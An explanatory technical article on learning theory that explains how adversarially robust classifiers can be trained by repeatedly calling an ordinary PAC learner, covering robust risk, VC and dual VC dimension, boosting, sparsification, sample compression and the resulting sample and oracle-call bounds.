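# Reducing adversarially robust learning to calls of a standard learner

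## Standard learning, robust learning, and what a reduction between them is

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and deliberately to make a classifier get it wrong. For example, noise too faint to see can make an image classifier mislabel a picture, and a small sticker on a traffic sign can mislead a self-driving car's vision system. Deep neural networks that do very well on unaltered inputs often fail badly on adversarial examples.

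Adversarially robust learning is the study of how to train classifiers that stay correct when an adversary tampers with their inputs. Many algorithms exist for ordinary learning, where nobody tampers with the inputs, so one natural approach is to build a robust algorithm around an unmodified ordinary one. This is a reduction, a construction that solves a harder problem by repeatedly calling a solver for an easier one. Stating how many calls the robust problem takes requires a few definitions from statistical learning theory.

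### Perturbations and robust risk

A classifier h takes an input x and gives it one of two labels, +1 or −1. Pairs (x, y) of an input and its correct label come from an unknown distribution, and the learner sees m independent pairs, its training set. The training set is clean. The adversary acts only at test time, when it may replace an input with another one. (Attacks on the training data are a separate problem with a literature of its own.)

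The perturbation set U(x) contains the inputs that the adversary may substitute for x. For images, a standard choice lets every pixel value change by at most a small amount ρ. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) uses this example. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) requires only that U(x) is never empty, so U can also describe stickers on a sign or any other change that one can specify.

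The largest number of perturbations allowed for any x, written |U|, is often enormous. For example, suppose an image has 28 by 28 pixels with whole-number grey values, and each pixel can move up or down by at most one step. Each of the 784 pixels then has three possible values, so |U| is 3 to the power 784, or about 10 to the power 374. With real-valued pixels, |U| is infinite. The logarithm of |U| is much smaller (about 1,243 in base 2 for the small image), so it matters a great deal whether the resources a reduction needs grow with |U| or only with log |U|.

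The robust risk of a classifier h is the probability that a random example has at least one allowed perturbation that h gets wrong:

R(h) = Pr over (x, y) [ h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x) ].

h counts as wrong on an example x if it misclassifies even one perturbation in U(x). If U(x) contains only x, the adversary cannot change the input, so the robust risk is the ordinary error rate.

A classifier can have zero ordinary error and still have positive robust risk. Suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed over two intervals, from 0 to 4 with label −1 and from 6 to 10 with label +1, and the adversary can shift an input by at most 0.5. A classifier that answers +1 from 5 upward has zero robust risk. If its cut-off is 4.2 instead, the ordinary error is still zero because no input lies between 4 and 6, but the adversary can push every input between 3.7 and 4 across the cut-off. The robust risk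 is then 0.3/8, or 3.75%.

### Learning with and without an adversary

The standard criterion for ordinary learning is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. It is defined for a class C of classifiers, such as all cut-offs on a line or all neural networks of one architecture. An algorithm PAC learns C if, for every error level ε and failure probability δ, there is a number of examples that suffices for it to return a classifier with error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The same number must suffice for every distribution on which some classifier in C makes no errors.

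*Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2020) defines robust PAC learning by replacing the error rate with robust risk throughout the standard definition. It assumes that some classifier in C has zero robust risk and requires the learner's output to have robust risk at most ε.

That first assumption defines the realizable case. In the agnostic case, C may contain no perfectly robust classifier, and the learner must come within ε of the lowest robust risk in the class. Robust realizability is a stronger condition than ordinary realizability, so the same data can be realizable for an ordinary learner and agnostic for a robust one. This would happen in the example above if the gap were closed, so that the inputs covered everything from 0 to 10 and the label changed at 5. The cut-off at 5 would still make no ordinary errors, but the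 adversary could move any input within 0.5 of it to the wrong side. Its robust risk would be 10%, and no other cut-off would do better.

A proper learner always returns a member of C, while an improper learner may return something outside C, such as a majority vote among several members. In ordinary PAC learning, a proper learner is always enough. One cannot assume this in the robust setting, and the reduction by Montasser and colleagues returns such a vote.

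### VC dimension and its dual

The number of examples ordinary learning needs depends on the richness of the class, usually measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d. This is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For cut-offs on a line, d is 1, because a single point can get either label, depending on which side of it the cut-off falls, but with two points, no cut-off gives +1 to the left one and −1 to the right one. A class is PAC learnable exactly when d is finite, and the number of examples needed grows in proportion to (d + log(1/δ))/ε.

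The dual VC dimension, d*, swaps the roles of points and classifiers. It is the size of the largest set of classifiers for which every possible pattern of +1 and −1 outputs occurs at some point. With two cut-offs, a point below both gets −1 from each, a point above both gets +1 from each, and a point in between gets +1 from the left cut-off and −1 from the right. No point gets −1 from the left and +1 from the right, so d* is 1 as well.

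The numbers d and d* can differ. Suppose the inputs are the eight strings of three bits, and the class consists of three classifiers, where the i-th classifier outputs +1 if the i-th bit is 1 and −1 if it is 0. The eight inputs split the three classifiers in all eight ways, so d* is 3. But d is only 1, because labelling two inputs in all four ways would take at least four classifiers.

When d = 1, the gap cannot be any wider. In general, d* is less than 2^(d+1), a bound that Montasser and colleagues credit to Patrick Assouad. To see why, suppose that points could split 2^(d+1) classifiers in every possible way. Number these classifiers in binary, using d+1 digits. For each digit position, there is then a point at which every classifier outputs its own digit in that position. The class therefore produces every possible labelling of these d+1 points, which contradicts the definition of d.

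For some classes, d* is exponentially larger than d, but for linear classifiers and some neural networks the two are equal or polynomially related. The dual dimension matters here because it governs how small a random sample of the voters can be while still giving the same majority vote as all of them.

### Black boxes, from weaker to stronger

A black box, or oracle, is a procedure that a reduction can run on a dataset of its choice and whose output it can use, without access to the procedure's internals. Each run is one oracle call. The three most important kinds of oracle differ in how strong their guarantees are.

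The weakest standard learner is a PAC learner with a fixed error, such as 1/3. Given enough examples from a distribution that some classifier in C fits perfectly, it returns, with a fixed probability such as 2/3, a classifier that is right at least two thirds of the time. It has no guarantee on data that no classifier in C fits. It also doesn't have to be proper. Montasser and colleagues require only that its outputs come from some class of finite VC dimension, possibly a much larger class than C, and in their bounds d and d* are the dimensions of that class of outputs. For a proper learner, d and d* are at most the corresponding dimensions of C.

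An empirical risk minimisation (ERM) oracle is stronger than a PAC learner. Given any dataset, even one with contradictory labels, it returns a member of C with the fewest errors on that dataset. If some member of C fits the data, the returned predictor makes no errors on it, so with enough examples the oracle is also a PAC learner. A PAC learner is not always an ERM oracle, because its predictor may make errors on the training data. The extra strength is useful in the agnostic case, where perfect robustness may be unattainable. Montasser's thesis assumes an ERM oracle for this case, although a PAC learner was enough when perfect robustness was attainable.

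The strongest oracle is the robust ERM oracle (RERM), which returns a member of C with the lowest robust risk on the training set, meaning the fewest examples with at least one misclassified perturbation. If U(x) contains only x, this is plain ERM. For any richer U, the adversary is part of the optimisation, so an algorithm that assumes this oracle assumes away much of the difficulty. Practitioners approximate RERM by adversarial training. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) notes that the reductions known so far all use weaker access to imitate a robust ERM oracle.

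### What counts as a reduction, and what it costs

Montasser and colleagues define a reduction for a given U as an algorithm that takes a training set and a black-box learner, called the base learner. The reduction calls the base learner T times, each time on a dataset of m₀ points that it constructs, and then outputs a classifier. It may choose its calls adaptively, for example by building the next dataset around the mistakes of the classifier from the previous call. The output can be any function from inputs to labels, so improper outputs are allowed. The reduction has no access to the base learner's internals, so it cannot, for instance, change the loss function that the base learner minimises.

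The reduction uses a learning algorithm as its black box, whereas some other methods repair one finished classifier. Montasser and colleagues contrast their setting with a method that Hadi Salman and co-workers proposed in 2020, which takes a pretrained classifier and an input and returns a label and a radius within which that label will not change. Even if the original classifier has low ordinary error, the label can be stable but wrong, and the radius may be smaller than the one that matters. A reduction, as the term is used here, must achieve low robust risk, which accounts for both correctness and stability.

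There are four costs to keep apart:

- the number of oracle calls, T
- the number of training examples, m
- the number of examples per call, m₀
- the running time, with the memory that goes with it

These measures can differ greatly on the same problem. The most direct way to use knowledge of U is to build the inflated dataset, which is the training set plus every allowed perturbation of each example, labelled as that example is. It has up to m|U| points. Building it requires no new training examples or oracle calls, but it takes time and memory proportional to |U|, which makes it infeasible for the small grey image above. T and m₀ also trade off, since one call on a very large dataset may replace many calls on small ones. A procedure that makes few oracle calls may therefore still need a lot of time and memory.

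### Why accuracy on the inflated dataset is not enough

Running the base learner once on the inflated dataset and getting high accuracy does not guarantee robustness. Accuracy is averaged over perturbations, but the adversary needs only one perturbation of an example that the predictor misclassifies.

Suppose there are m = 1,000 training examples with u = 100 perturbations each, all different, so the inflated dataset has 100,000 points. The base learner returns a classifier with 99% accuracy on these points. It therefore makes 1,000 errors, and there could be exactly one for each example. In that case, every example has a perturbation that the classifier gets wrong, so the robust risk on the training set is 1, the worst possible value. Testing the classifier on random perturbations from this dataset would still show about 99% accuracy.

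Let e be the error rate on the inflated dataset, which has u perturbations per example. If the classifier gets all u perturbations of a few examples wrong and everything else right, the robust risk on the training set is e. If the errors are spread over as many examples as possible, the robust risk is u times e, capped at 1. An error rate of 1/u can therefore mean a robust risk of 1. If the base learner is guaranteed only to have an error of at most 1/3, the upper bound on the robust risk is u/3, which guarantees nothing once u reaches 3.

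Guaranteeing that no training example is open to attack requires zero errors on the inflated dataset. A single error there is an error rate of 1/(mu), so one call is guaranteed to suffice only if its error is below 1/(mu), here one in 100,000. A PAC learner can in principle go that low, but the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to 1/ε, and hence to mu, so the size of the call grows with |U|. In the realizable case, an ERM oracle also makes no errors if it receives all mu points together, but the size of that call grows with |U| too.

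Outside the realizable case, even an exact ERM oracle can return a classifier that doesn't minimize robust risk. Suppose there are ten examples with ten perturbations each, and only two candidate classifiers. Classifier A misclassifies one perturbation of every example, so it makes ten errors and has robust risk 1. Classifier B misclassifies all ten perturbations of two examples and none of the others, so it makes twenty errors but has robust risk 0.2. An ERM oracle on the inflated dataset returns A because it minimizes the number of misclassified perturbations. A robust ERM oracle returns B because it minimizes the number of examples with at least one misclassified perturbation. This difference in objectives is why robust ERM ranks above ERM.

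### What a wrapper would have to achieve

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in 2019 that every PAC-learnable class is also robustly PAC learnable. However, their algorithm was complicated and inefficient, and it can be read as relying on a robust ERM oracle, so it did not use an ordinary learner. The 2020 paper has a more practical motivation. Many systems in use run standard learning with no robustness guarantee, and a generic wrapper would add that guarantee without changes to the system inside. The same wrapper would work for any perturbation set, and a better base learner could replace the old one without new theory.

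Such a wrapper exists in the realizable case. The base learner is guaranteed to reach ordinary accuracy of two thirds on whatever data it gets, and the reduction must use it to produce a classifier with low robust risk on new examples as well as on the training set. The remaining questions are mostly how many calls this takes, how fast that number must grow with |U|, and which stronger black boxes, if any, would stop it from growing.

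## Reaching zero robust training error by boosting

Boosting combines many mediocre classifiers into an accurate one. It runs a learner repeatedly on the same data, each time putting more weight on the points that earlier classifiers got wrong, and then takes a vote among the resulting classifiers. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant first asked whether this could work in general, and Robert Schapire and Yoav Freund later showed that it does, as Moran and Yehudayoff (2015) recount in *Sample compression schemes for VC classes*.

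The reduction of Montasser and colleagues uses boosting in two nested loops. The inner loop, ZeroRobustLoss, takes a clean dataset and returns a classifier with zero robust risk on that dataset. The outer loop deals with examples outside the training set. Only the inner loop calls the base learner.

### The inner loop step by step

ZeroRobustLoss receives a clean dataset L of m examples and works as follows:

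1. Build the inflated dataset. Let N be its size, which is at most m|U|, and give each point the weight 1/N.
2. Draw m₀ points at random from the inflated dataset, with probabilities equal to their weights.
3. Run the base learner on these m₀ points, then add up the weights of all the inflated points that the returned classifier gets wrong. If the total is more than 1/3, discard the classifier and go back to step 2.
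4. Otherwise, keep the classifier as a voter. Lower the weight of every inflated point that it gets right, and rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are T voters.
6. Draw a small random sample of the voters. If their majority vote is right on every inflated point, return that vote. If not, draw again.

Steps 2 to 5 are an algorithm called α-Boost, which Montasser and colleagues take from Schapire and Freund's 2012 textbook on boosting. If D_t(z) is the weight of point z in round t, y is its label and h_t is the voter from that round, the update in step 4 is

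D_{t+1}(z) = D_t(z) · e^(−2α) / Z_t if h_t(z) = y, and D_t(z) / Z_t otherwise.

Z_t is the number that makes the new weights sum to 1. The step size α is the same in every round:

α = ½ ln(1 + √(2 ln N / T)).

After T = 112 ln N rounds, rounded up, at least 5/9 of the voters are guaranteed to be right on each inflated point. With this T, the square root equals √(1/56) for any N, and e^(−2α) is about 0.88. Each correct vote therefore reduces a point's weight by about 12% before rescaling.

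A black-box learner accepts only an unweighted list of examples, so for each call the reduction samples m₀ points according to their weights. Montasser and colleagues set m₀ at O(d d* log d*), where O(·) hides a constant factor, so the number of examples per call doesn't depend on |U|.

Step 3 relies on the assumption that some classifier in C has zero robust risk on L. That classifier labels every point in the inflated dataset correctly, so C can fit the data perfectly whatever the weights, and the base learner's guarantee applies in every round. If each call succeeds with probability at least 2/3, a round takes at most 1.5 calls on average. If C contains no perfectly robust classifier, the guarantee no longer applies, and steps 2 and 3 could repeat forever. This can happen when two training examples with opposite labels share a perturbation, which then appears in the inflated dataset under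 both labels.

The inflated dataset contains every perturbation of every example in L, so a vote that classifies every point in it correctly has zero robust risk on L. In the realizable case, ZeroRobustLoss can therefore replace a robust ERM oracle, except that its output is a vote and may lie outside C.

### Nine points and three rounds

Suppose there are three training examples, a, b and c, with three perturbations each. The inflated dataset has nine points: a1, a2, a3, b1 and so on. In this example, a correct vote halves a point's weight instead of reducing it by 12%, so that the weights change visibly within a few rounds.

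In round 1 every point has weight 1/9. Suppose the base learner returns a classifier h₁ that gets a1, b1 and c1 wrong. Its weighted error is 1/3, so the procedure keeps it and gives those three points twice the weight of the others. In round 2 the base learner returns h₂, which gets a2, b2 and c2 wrong, and in round 3 it returns h₃, which gets a3, b3 and c3 wrong.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
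|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a1, b1 and c1 (each) | 1/9 | 1/6 | 2/15 |
| Weight of a2, b2 and c2 (each) | 1/9 | 1/12 | 2/15 |
| Weight of a3, b3 and c3 (each) | 1/9 | 1/12 | 1/15 |
| Points the new voter gets wrong | a1, b1, c1 | a2, b2, c2 | a3, b3, c3 |
| Weighted error of the new voter | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 |

Each of these classifiers has a robust risk of 1 on the training set, because it misclassifies one perturbation of every example. Their majority vote has a robust risk of 0, because every point gets two correct votes out of three.

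The base learner could be less helpful than this. In round 3, a1 and b1 together have weight 4/15, below 1/3, so the base learner may return a classifier that gets both of them wrong again. Two of the three voters, and therefore the majority, would then be wrong on both points. But the two points would then hold 8/19 of the weight, more than 1/3, so the next voter would have to get at least one of them right. The guarantee has to cover the least helpful base learner possible, and for nine points, with the smaller 12% step, it requires 247 rounds.

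### Why the number of rounds is logarithmic

To see why, suppose the weights are not rescaled and every inflated point starts with weight 1, so the total starts at N. In each round, the new voter is right on points that hold at least two thirds of the total weight, and each of these points loses 11.8% of its weight. The total therefore falls by at least 7.9% per round, and after T rounds it is at most N × 0.921^T.

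Now consider a point on which only 5/9 of the voters are right. It has lost 11.8% of its weight 5T/9 times, so its weight is 0.882^(5T/9), or about 0.933^T. A single point can't weigh more than all the points together, so

0.933^T ≤ N × 0.921^T.

The ratio of the left side to the right side grows by about 1.2% each round. It starts at 1/N and reaches 1 after about 82 ln N rounds. From then on the inequality is false, so no such point can exist. A point with fewer correct votes would have more weight, so the argument rules it out sooner. The 112 ln N rounds in the guarantee are more than enough.

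Moran and Yehudayoff describe Freund's original argument, which reaches the same conclusion from the error of the majority vote, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. On N equally weighted points, the smallest error above zero is 1/N, so the error must be zero once it falls below 1/N. This takes a number of rounds proportional to log N.

The constant 112 is not special. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses a general bound for multiplicative-weights algorithms, which include α-Boost. Such an algorithm spreads weight over N options and incurs a loss between 0 and 1 in each round. With a well-chosen step size, its total loss over k rounds exceeds that of the best single option by at most √((k/2) ln N).

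To apply this bound to boosting, let the options be the inflated points, and let a point's loss be 1 whenever a voter is right on it. The weighted loss is then at least 2/3 in every round. So even the point with the fewest correct votes gets a share of at least

2/3 − √(ln N / (2T)).

This share exceeds 1/2 once T is above 18 ln N, and reaches 5/9 at 40.5 ln N. A better step size would therefore cut the number of rounds by more than half, but it would still grow with ln N.

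### A thousand examples with a million perturbations each

If m = 1,000 training examples have u = 2^20 perturbations each, all different, the inflated dataset has N = 1,048,576,000 points. The natural logarithm of N is about 20.77, and multiplying by 112 and rounding up gives 2,327 rounds.

Without an adversary, N would be 1,000 and the same formula would give 774 rounds. Multiplying the number of perturbations by a million only triples the number of rounds, and each further doubling of u adds about 78. At 1.5 calls per round, the expected number of oracle calls is at most about 3,500. Each call needs a weighted error of only 1/3, whereas a single call on the inflated dataset would need an error below one in a billion to guarantee zero robust training error.

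The number of rounds, and so of calls to the learner, stays modest even for the small grey image discussed earlier, which has 3^784 perturbations. With 1,000 such images, the formula gives about 97,000 rounds. But steps 3 and 4 still go through all N points in every round, unless the algorithm has some other access to the perturbations.

The 2,327 rounds also have to run one after another, even with more machines, because the weights in each round depend on the voter from the round before. Montasser points out that boosting is inherently sequential and in general cannot be parallelised.

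### Why voters should be right more than half the time

Boosting runs for enough rounds for 5/9 of the voters to be right. A majority vote needs only slightly more than half, but the extra margin allows step 6 to replace the long vote with a short one.

Moran and Yehudayoff analyze the vote using game theory, and their argument shows how large its margin can be. In their game, one player picks a point, the other picks a classifier, and the second player wins if the classifier is right on the point. For every weighting of the points, the base learner can produce a classifier that is right on two thirds of the weight. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, there is a single weighting of the classifiers such that, on every point, a classifier drawn according to it is right with probability at least 2/3.

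So there is an ideal weighted vote with a share of 2/3 on every inflated point. The theorem doesn't give a way to find it, but boosting finds a vote nearly as good. Stopping after 112 ln N rounds lowers the share by at most 1/9, which leaves at least 5/9. That is 1/18 above one half, and sparsification can use up this margin.

### Sparsification

Montasser and colleagues use a technique from Moran and Yehudayoff called sparsification, which draws n of the T voters at random with replacement. The voters come from a class of outputs with dual VC dimension d*. If n is of order (d* + log(1/δ))/ε², then with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of correct votes in the sample is within ε of the share among all T voters, simultaneously for every input.

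Montasser and colleagues set ε to 1/18 and δ to 1/3. The share of correct votes on each inflated point was at least 5/9, so in the sample it is more than 5/9 − 1/18 = 1/2, and the majority vote is still correct on every inflated point. This takes O(d*) voters, a bound that does not depend on T, N or |U|. A draw succeeds with probability at least 2/3, so 1.5 draws are enough on average. The algorithm can check each draw against the inflated dataset, and redrawing requires no oracle calls because the voters already exist.

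An elementary argument requires many more voters, so it is surprising that so few suffice. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tail bound for averages, the probability that one fixed point loses its majority is at most e^(−n/162). There are N points, so the probability that at least one of them loses its majority is at most N e^(−n/162). To push this bound below 1/3, n has to be above 162 ln(3N). In the example with 2^20 perturbations, this is about 3,540 voters, which is more than the 2,327 in the original vote. The number also grows with log |U|, a dependence that sparsification has to remove.

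This argument overestimates the required sample because it counts each of the billion points as a separate risk. If each of the T voters gives the same output at two points, the sample gives the same vote at both, so the two points are one risk. We therefore only need to count the different patterns of outputs that the voters can produce, and the dual VC dimension limits the number of patterns. For cut-offs on a line, d* is 1, and 2,327 cut-offs can produce at most 2,328 patterns, however many points there are. Counting patterns instead of points reduces the required sample from about 3,540 voters to about 1,430.

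This count still depends slightly on T, but a full uniform convergence argument removes that dependence. Uniform convergence usually means that one random sample of points gives a good estimate of the error of every classifier in a class at once, provided the class has finite VC dimension. Moran and Yehudayoff swap the roles of points and classifiers. Every input x defines a yes-or-no test on classifiers, namely whether the classifier outputs +1 at x. These tests form the dual class, which has VC dimension d*. One random sample of classifiers therefore gives a good estimate of the vote at every input at once, even if there are infinitely many inputs.

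The number of voters needed depends on d*, which is exponential in d for some classes. For linear classifiers in r dimensions, d* is at most r, because they take the sign of an inner product, and swapping the input and the weights doesn't change that product.

The constant in O(d*) can be very large. *Sample Compression for Real-Valued Learners* (2018) gets 64(2309 + 16d*) voters for a similar boosting procedure. With d* = 1, this is 148,800, about 64 times the 2,327 voters in the example and more than the 97,000 for the grey images. At these sizes, a user who wanted a short vote would do better to keep the original voters, or to try small samples and check them. The value of sparsification here is theoretical, because it proves that a fixed number of voters is enough for any |U|, which the rest of the reduction requires.

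A vote can now be described briefly even when d* is exponential in d. Cai and colleagues specify the voters through a small set of unlabelled points. They fix an ordering of the whole class in advance, and for every labelling of these points that the class can produce, the first classifier in the ordering with that labelling becomes a voter. The description needs only O(d² log² d) examples plus a few extra bits. But the vote may contain a very large number of classifiers, and constructing it requires knowledge of the entire class. A black-box learner doesn't provide this knowledge, so a reduction that has only such a learner can't simply use this method in place of step 6.

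### How complex the resulting vote can be

After sparsification, ZeroRobustLoss outputs a majority vote of k = O(d*) classifiers from the base learner's class of outputs. The outer loop will treat ZeroRobustLoss as a learner, so we need to know the VC dimension and dual VC dimension of the class of all such votes.

The VC dimension of this class is O(d d* log d*), a result that Montasser and colleagues take from Anselm Blumer and co-workers. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension d can label n points in at most (en/d)^d ways when n is at least d. A vote of k classifiers combines k such labellings, so votes can label the points in at most (en/d)^(dk) ways. Because 2^n grows faster in n than (en/d)^(dk), votes can produce all 2^n possible labellings only while n is at most of order d k log k. Setting k = O(d*) gives the bound.

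The dual VC dimension is only O(d* log d*), by a lemma that Montasser and colleagues prove themselves. A set of n different votes, each made up of k classifiers, uses nk classifiers in total. A point fixes the outputs of all nk classifiers, and these outputs determine the results of the n votes. Points can produce at most (enk/d*)^(d*) different patterns of outputs on nk classifiers. To split the n votes in every possible way, there must be at least 2^n patterns, so n can be at most of order d* log k.

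In the VC bound, k multiplies the exponent because the voters can be chosen separately, whereas k appears only inside the logarithm in the dual bound because a single point determines the output of every voter. For example, if d and d* are both 10 and k is 100, the counting arguments limit the VC dimension to about 11,600 and the dual VC dimension to 116.

These are upper limits, and the actual values can be far lower. For instance, the majority vote of an odd number of cut-offs on a line is the middle cut-off, so both dimensions stay at 1.

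Without sparsification, k would equal T = 112 ln N, and both limits would grow with |U|. The outer loop uses the VC dimension to set how many examples ZeroRobustLoss must fit before its output is reliable on the rest of the weighted training data. It uses the dual dimension to sparsify a second vote, whose voters are outputs of ZeroRobustLoss. If either limit grew with |U|, the number of training examples in the final guarantee would grow too.

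## From robust training error to robust test error

ZeroRobustLoss fits every perturbation of every training example, but a learner also has to be robust on new examples, and fitting the training set doesn't guarantee that. In the realizable case, a classifier could achieve zero robust risk on the training set by memorising it, giving each perturbation of a stored example that example's label, and predicting +1 everywhere else.

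In ordinary learning, when the VC dimension is finite, uniform convergence keeps training error close to test error for every classifier in the class, given a large enough training set. Any classifier in the class that fits the training set therefore also has low test error. The same reasoning fails for robust risk, even when the VC dimension is 1.

### A simple class that defeats every proper learner

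Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, constructed a class that shows this. The construction uses 3m points with label +1 whose perturbation sets don't overlap. Each classifier picks m of these points, answers −1 on one perturbation of each, and answers +1 everywhere else. No two classifiers answer −1 on the same perturbation. If one classifier answers −1 on two perturbations, every other classifier answers +1 on both, so the class cannot label any two inputs in all four ways and its VC dimension is 1. The class contains a classifier for every choice of m points. If the data come from only 2m of the 3m points, the classifier that errs only on perturbations of the other m points has zero robust risk. A proper learner that has seen m examples must also pick a classifier from the class, but it cannot tell which of the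 unseen points belong to the data. For some choice of the 2m points, its expected robust risk is at least 1/4, and with probability at least 1/7 its robust risk is above 1/8. Combining such constructions for every m gives a single class that no proper learner can learn robustly from any number of examples.

A robust ERM oracle is a proper learner, so it can return a classifier that is perfectly robust on the training set but not on new data. The construction needs large perturbation sets because each classifier that is vulnerable at a point needs its own adversarial perturbation there. It needs about 245,000 perturbations per point to make proper learners fail when they see 8 examples, and about 1.6 million when they see 9. The number of examples that a proper learner needs can therefore grow with log |U|.

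An improper learner can succeed on this class by returning the majority vote of any three different classifiers. Their weak spots do not overlap, so the vote predicts +1 everywhere and has zero robust risk. But not every majority vote has low robust risk. Three copies of one classifier vote exactly as that classifier does, so the class of all votes contains every bad classifier in the original class. The reduction therefore needs another argument to show that the vote ZeroRobustLoss returns is robust on new examples.

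### Sample compression

That argument is sample compression. A learner compresses its training set of m examples to k if a rule fixed in advance can rebuild the learner's output from those k examples. For example, suppose the classifiers are cut-offs on a line and the adversary can shift an input by at most 0.5. In the realizable case, the learner can store just the smallest training input with label +1, so k is 1. Placing the cut-off 0.5 below that input gives a classifier that is robust on the whole training set.

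The other m − k examples then work almost like a test set, because the rule doesn't use them. They are not quite a test set, since the learner looked at all m examples before deciding which ones to store. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth showed in 1986 how to correct for this choice, and Montasser and colleagues extended the argument to robust risk in 2019. If the classifier h rebuilt from k examples has zero robust risk on all m, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

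R(h) ≤ (k ln m + ln(1/δ)) / (m − k).

The proof starts with a classifier rebuilt from the examples at k fixed positions in the training set. If its robust risk is above ε, the probability that it is robust on all the remaining examples is at most (1 − ε)^(m−k), which is at most e^(−ε(m−k)). There are m^k ways to choose the positions in order, so the probability that some choice gives a classifier that is robust on the remaining examples but has robust risk above ε is at most m^k e^(−ε(m−k)). This equals δ when ε is the right-hand side of the bound.

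For each remaining example, the proof needs only a yes or no: is the classifier right on all its perturbations? The size of the perturbation sets plays no part, and neither does the VC dimension. What matters is how many examples the learner must store. With δ = 5%, the bound on the robust risk is:

| Stored examples, k | m = 1,000 | m = 10,000 | m = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99% | 0.12% | 0.015% |
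| 10 | 7.3% | 0.95% | 0.12% |
| 100 | 77% | 9.3% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | no guarantee | no guarantee | 11.6% |

The memorising classifier has to store all m examples, so it gets no guarantee at any m.

### The outer loop step by step

To use this bound, the reduction must output a vote that a fixed rule can rebuild from a few of the original training examples. The vote from a single run of ZeroRobustLoss doesn't qualify, because the base learner trained each voter on particular perturbations. The outer loop of Montasser and colleagues produces voters that depend on original examples only:

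1. Inflate the whole training set S and give every point the same weight.
2. Draw m₀ points from the inflated dataset, with probabilities equal to their weights.
3. Project the draw: replace each perturbation with the training example it came from. The result is a clean dataset L of at most m₀ original examples.
4. Run ZeroRobustLoss on L. It returns a short vote f that is right on every perturbation of every example in L.
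5. Keep f as a voter and update the weights as in the inner loop. Return to step 2 until there are O(log(m|U|)) voters.
6. Sparsify: draw O(d* log d*) of the voters at random and output their majority vote if it is right on every inflated point. If not, draw again.

Steps 2 to 5 run α-Boost again, with ZeroRobustLoss in place of the base learner, so the final output is a vote over predictors that are themselves votes.

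Boosting works only if each voter has a weighted error of at most 1/3 on the inflated dataset. Every drawn point is a perturbation of some example in L, so f classifies all m₀ of them correctly. It must also be correct on most of the weight outside the draw. This requirement concerns ordinary error on individual points, so uniform convergence applies. The votes that ZeroRobustLoss can return form a class of VC dimension O(d d* log d*). If m₀ is of the same order, then with positive probability every vote in this class that fits the draw has a weighted error below 1/3. The reduction can measure the error and draw again if it is too large.

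Suppose there are three training examples, a, b and c, with three perturbations each, and the draw is a2, b1 and b3. Projection turns the draw into the dataset {a, b}. ZeroRobustLoss inflates this dataset to six points and returns a vote that is right on all six, including the three that were not in the draw. If the vote is wrong on c1, c2 and c3, their share of the weight rises, and the next draw is more likely to include one of them.

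### Why the projection is essential

Anyone who knows U and has the base learner can rebuild a voter from its dataset L by inflating L again and rerunning ZeroRobustLoss. (The procedure is randomized, but one can fix the random bits before seeing the data and reuse them.) Storing the dataset L of each voter that remains after step 6 is therefore enough to rebuild the final vote.

The weights on the inflated dataset only determine which examples go into each L. The compression bound covers every possible choice of examples, so it holds even if there are billions of weights and they depend on all of S. The compression scheme doesn't have to store the perturbations, because U generates them from the originals.

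Without the projection, the stored points would be perturbations. Each could then be any of m|U| points instead of any of m, and the same counting argument would give

R(h) ≤ (k ln(m|U|) + ln(1/δ)) / (m − k).

With k = 10, m = 1,000 and 2^20 perturbations per example, the bound rises from 7.3% to 21%. For the small grey image with 3^784 perturbations, ln(m|U|) is about 868 instead of 6.9, so the bound guarantees nothing with a thousand examples. If the perturbation sets are infinite, it guarantees nothing with any number of examples. Montasser and colleagues call the projection crucial because the compression has to use the original examples.

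This calculation also shows the benefit of the outer loop, which removes log |U| from the number of examples needed but multiplies the number of calls by a second factor of that size. A single run of ZeroRobustLoss on the whole training set would also come with a guarantee on new examples, but only if m grew in proportion to log |U|.

### The full guarantee

The final vote has O(d* log d*) voters, and each requires O(d d* log d*) stored examples. Multiplying the two gives the total number of stored examples, up to a constant:

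K = d d*² log² d*.

Without step 6, the number of voters would be O(log(m|U|)), and K would grow with |U| despite the projection.

Putting K into the compression bound and solving for m gives the theorem that Montasser and colleagues proved in 2020. For any perturbation sets of finite size, any class and any PAC learner for that class, the reduction reaches robust risk at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, using

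m = O( (K/ε) log(K/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε ) training examples and

O( (log m + log |U|)² + log(1/δ) ) oracle calls.

As before, d and d* are the dimensions of the class of the base learner's outputs. Each factor has a definite origin:

| Factor | Origin |
|---|---|
| d d* log d* in K | Size of each L, set by the VC dimension of the votes from ZeroRobustLoss |
| d* log d* in K | Number of voters left in step 6, set by the dual VC dimension of those votes |
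| log(K/ε) | The ln m in the compression bound |
| One factor log m + log \|U\| | Rounds of the outer loop |
| The other factor log m + log \|U\| | Rounds of the inner loop, each time it runs |
| log(1/δ) in the calls | Repeated calls when the base learner fails |

The square is there because the loops are nested. Suppose there are a million training examples with 2^20 perturbations each, and each L contains 100 examples. With the constant 112 from the boosting guarantee, the outer loop takes 3,100 rounds. In each round, ZeroRobustLoss runs on about 105 million inflated points and takes 2,069 inner rounds. The total is about 6.4 million inner rounds, or about 9.6 million expected calls at 1.5 calls per round. A single run of ZeroRobustLoss on the whole training set would take about 4,650 expected calls.

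The term log(1/δ) is small by comparison. The number of attempts in a round is random, but over many rounds the total stays close to its average, and O(log(1/δ)) extra calls are enough to cover the unlucky cases.

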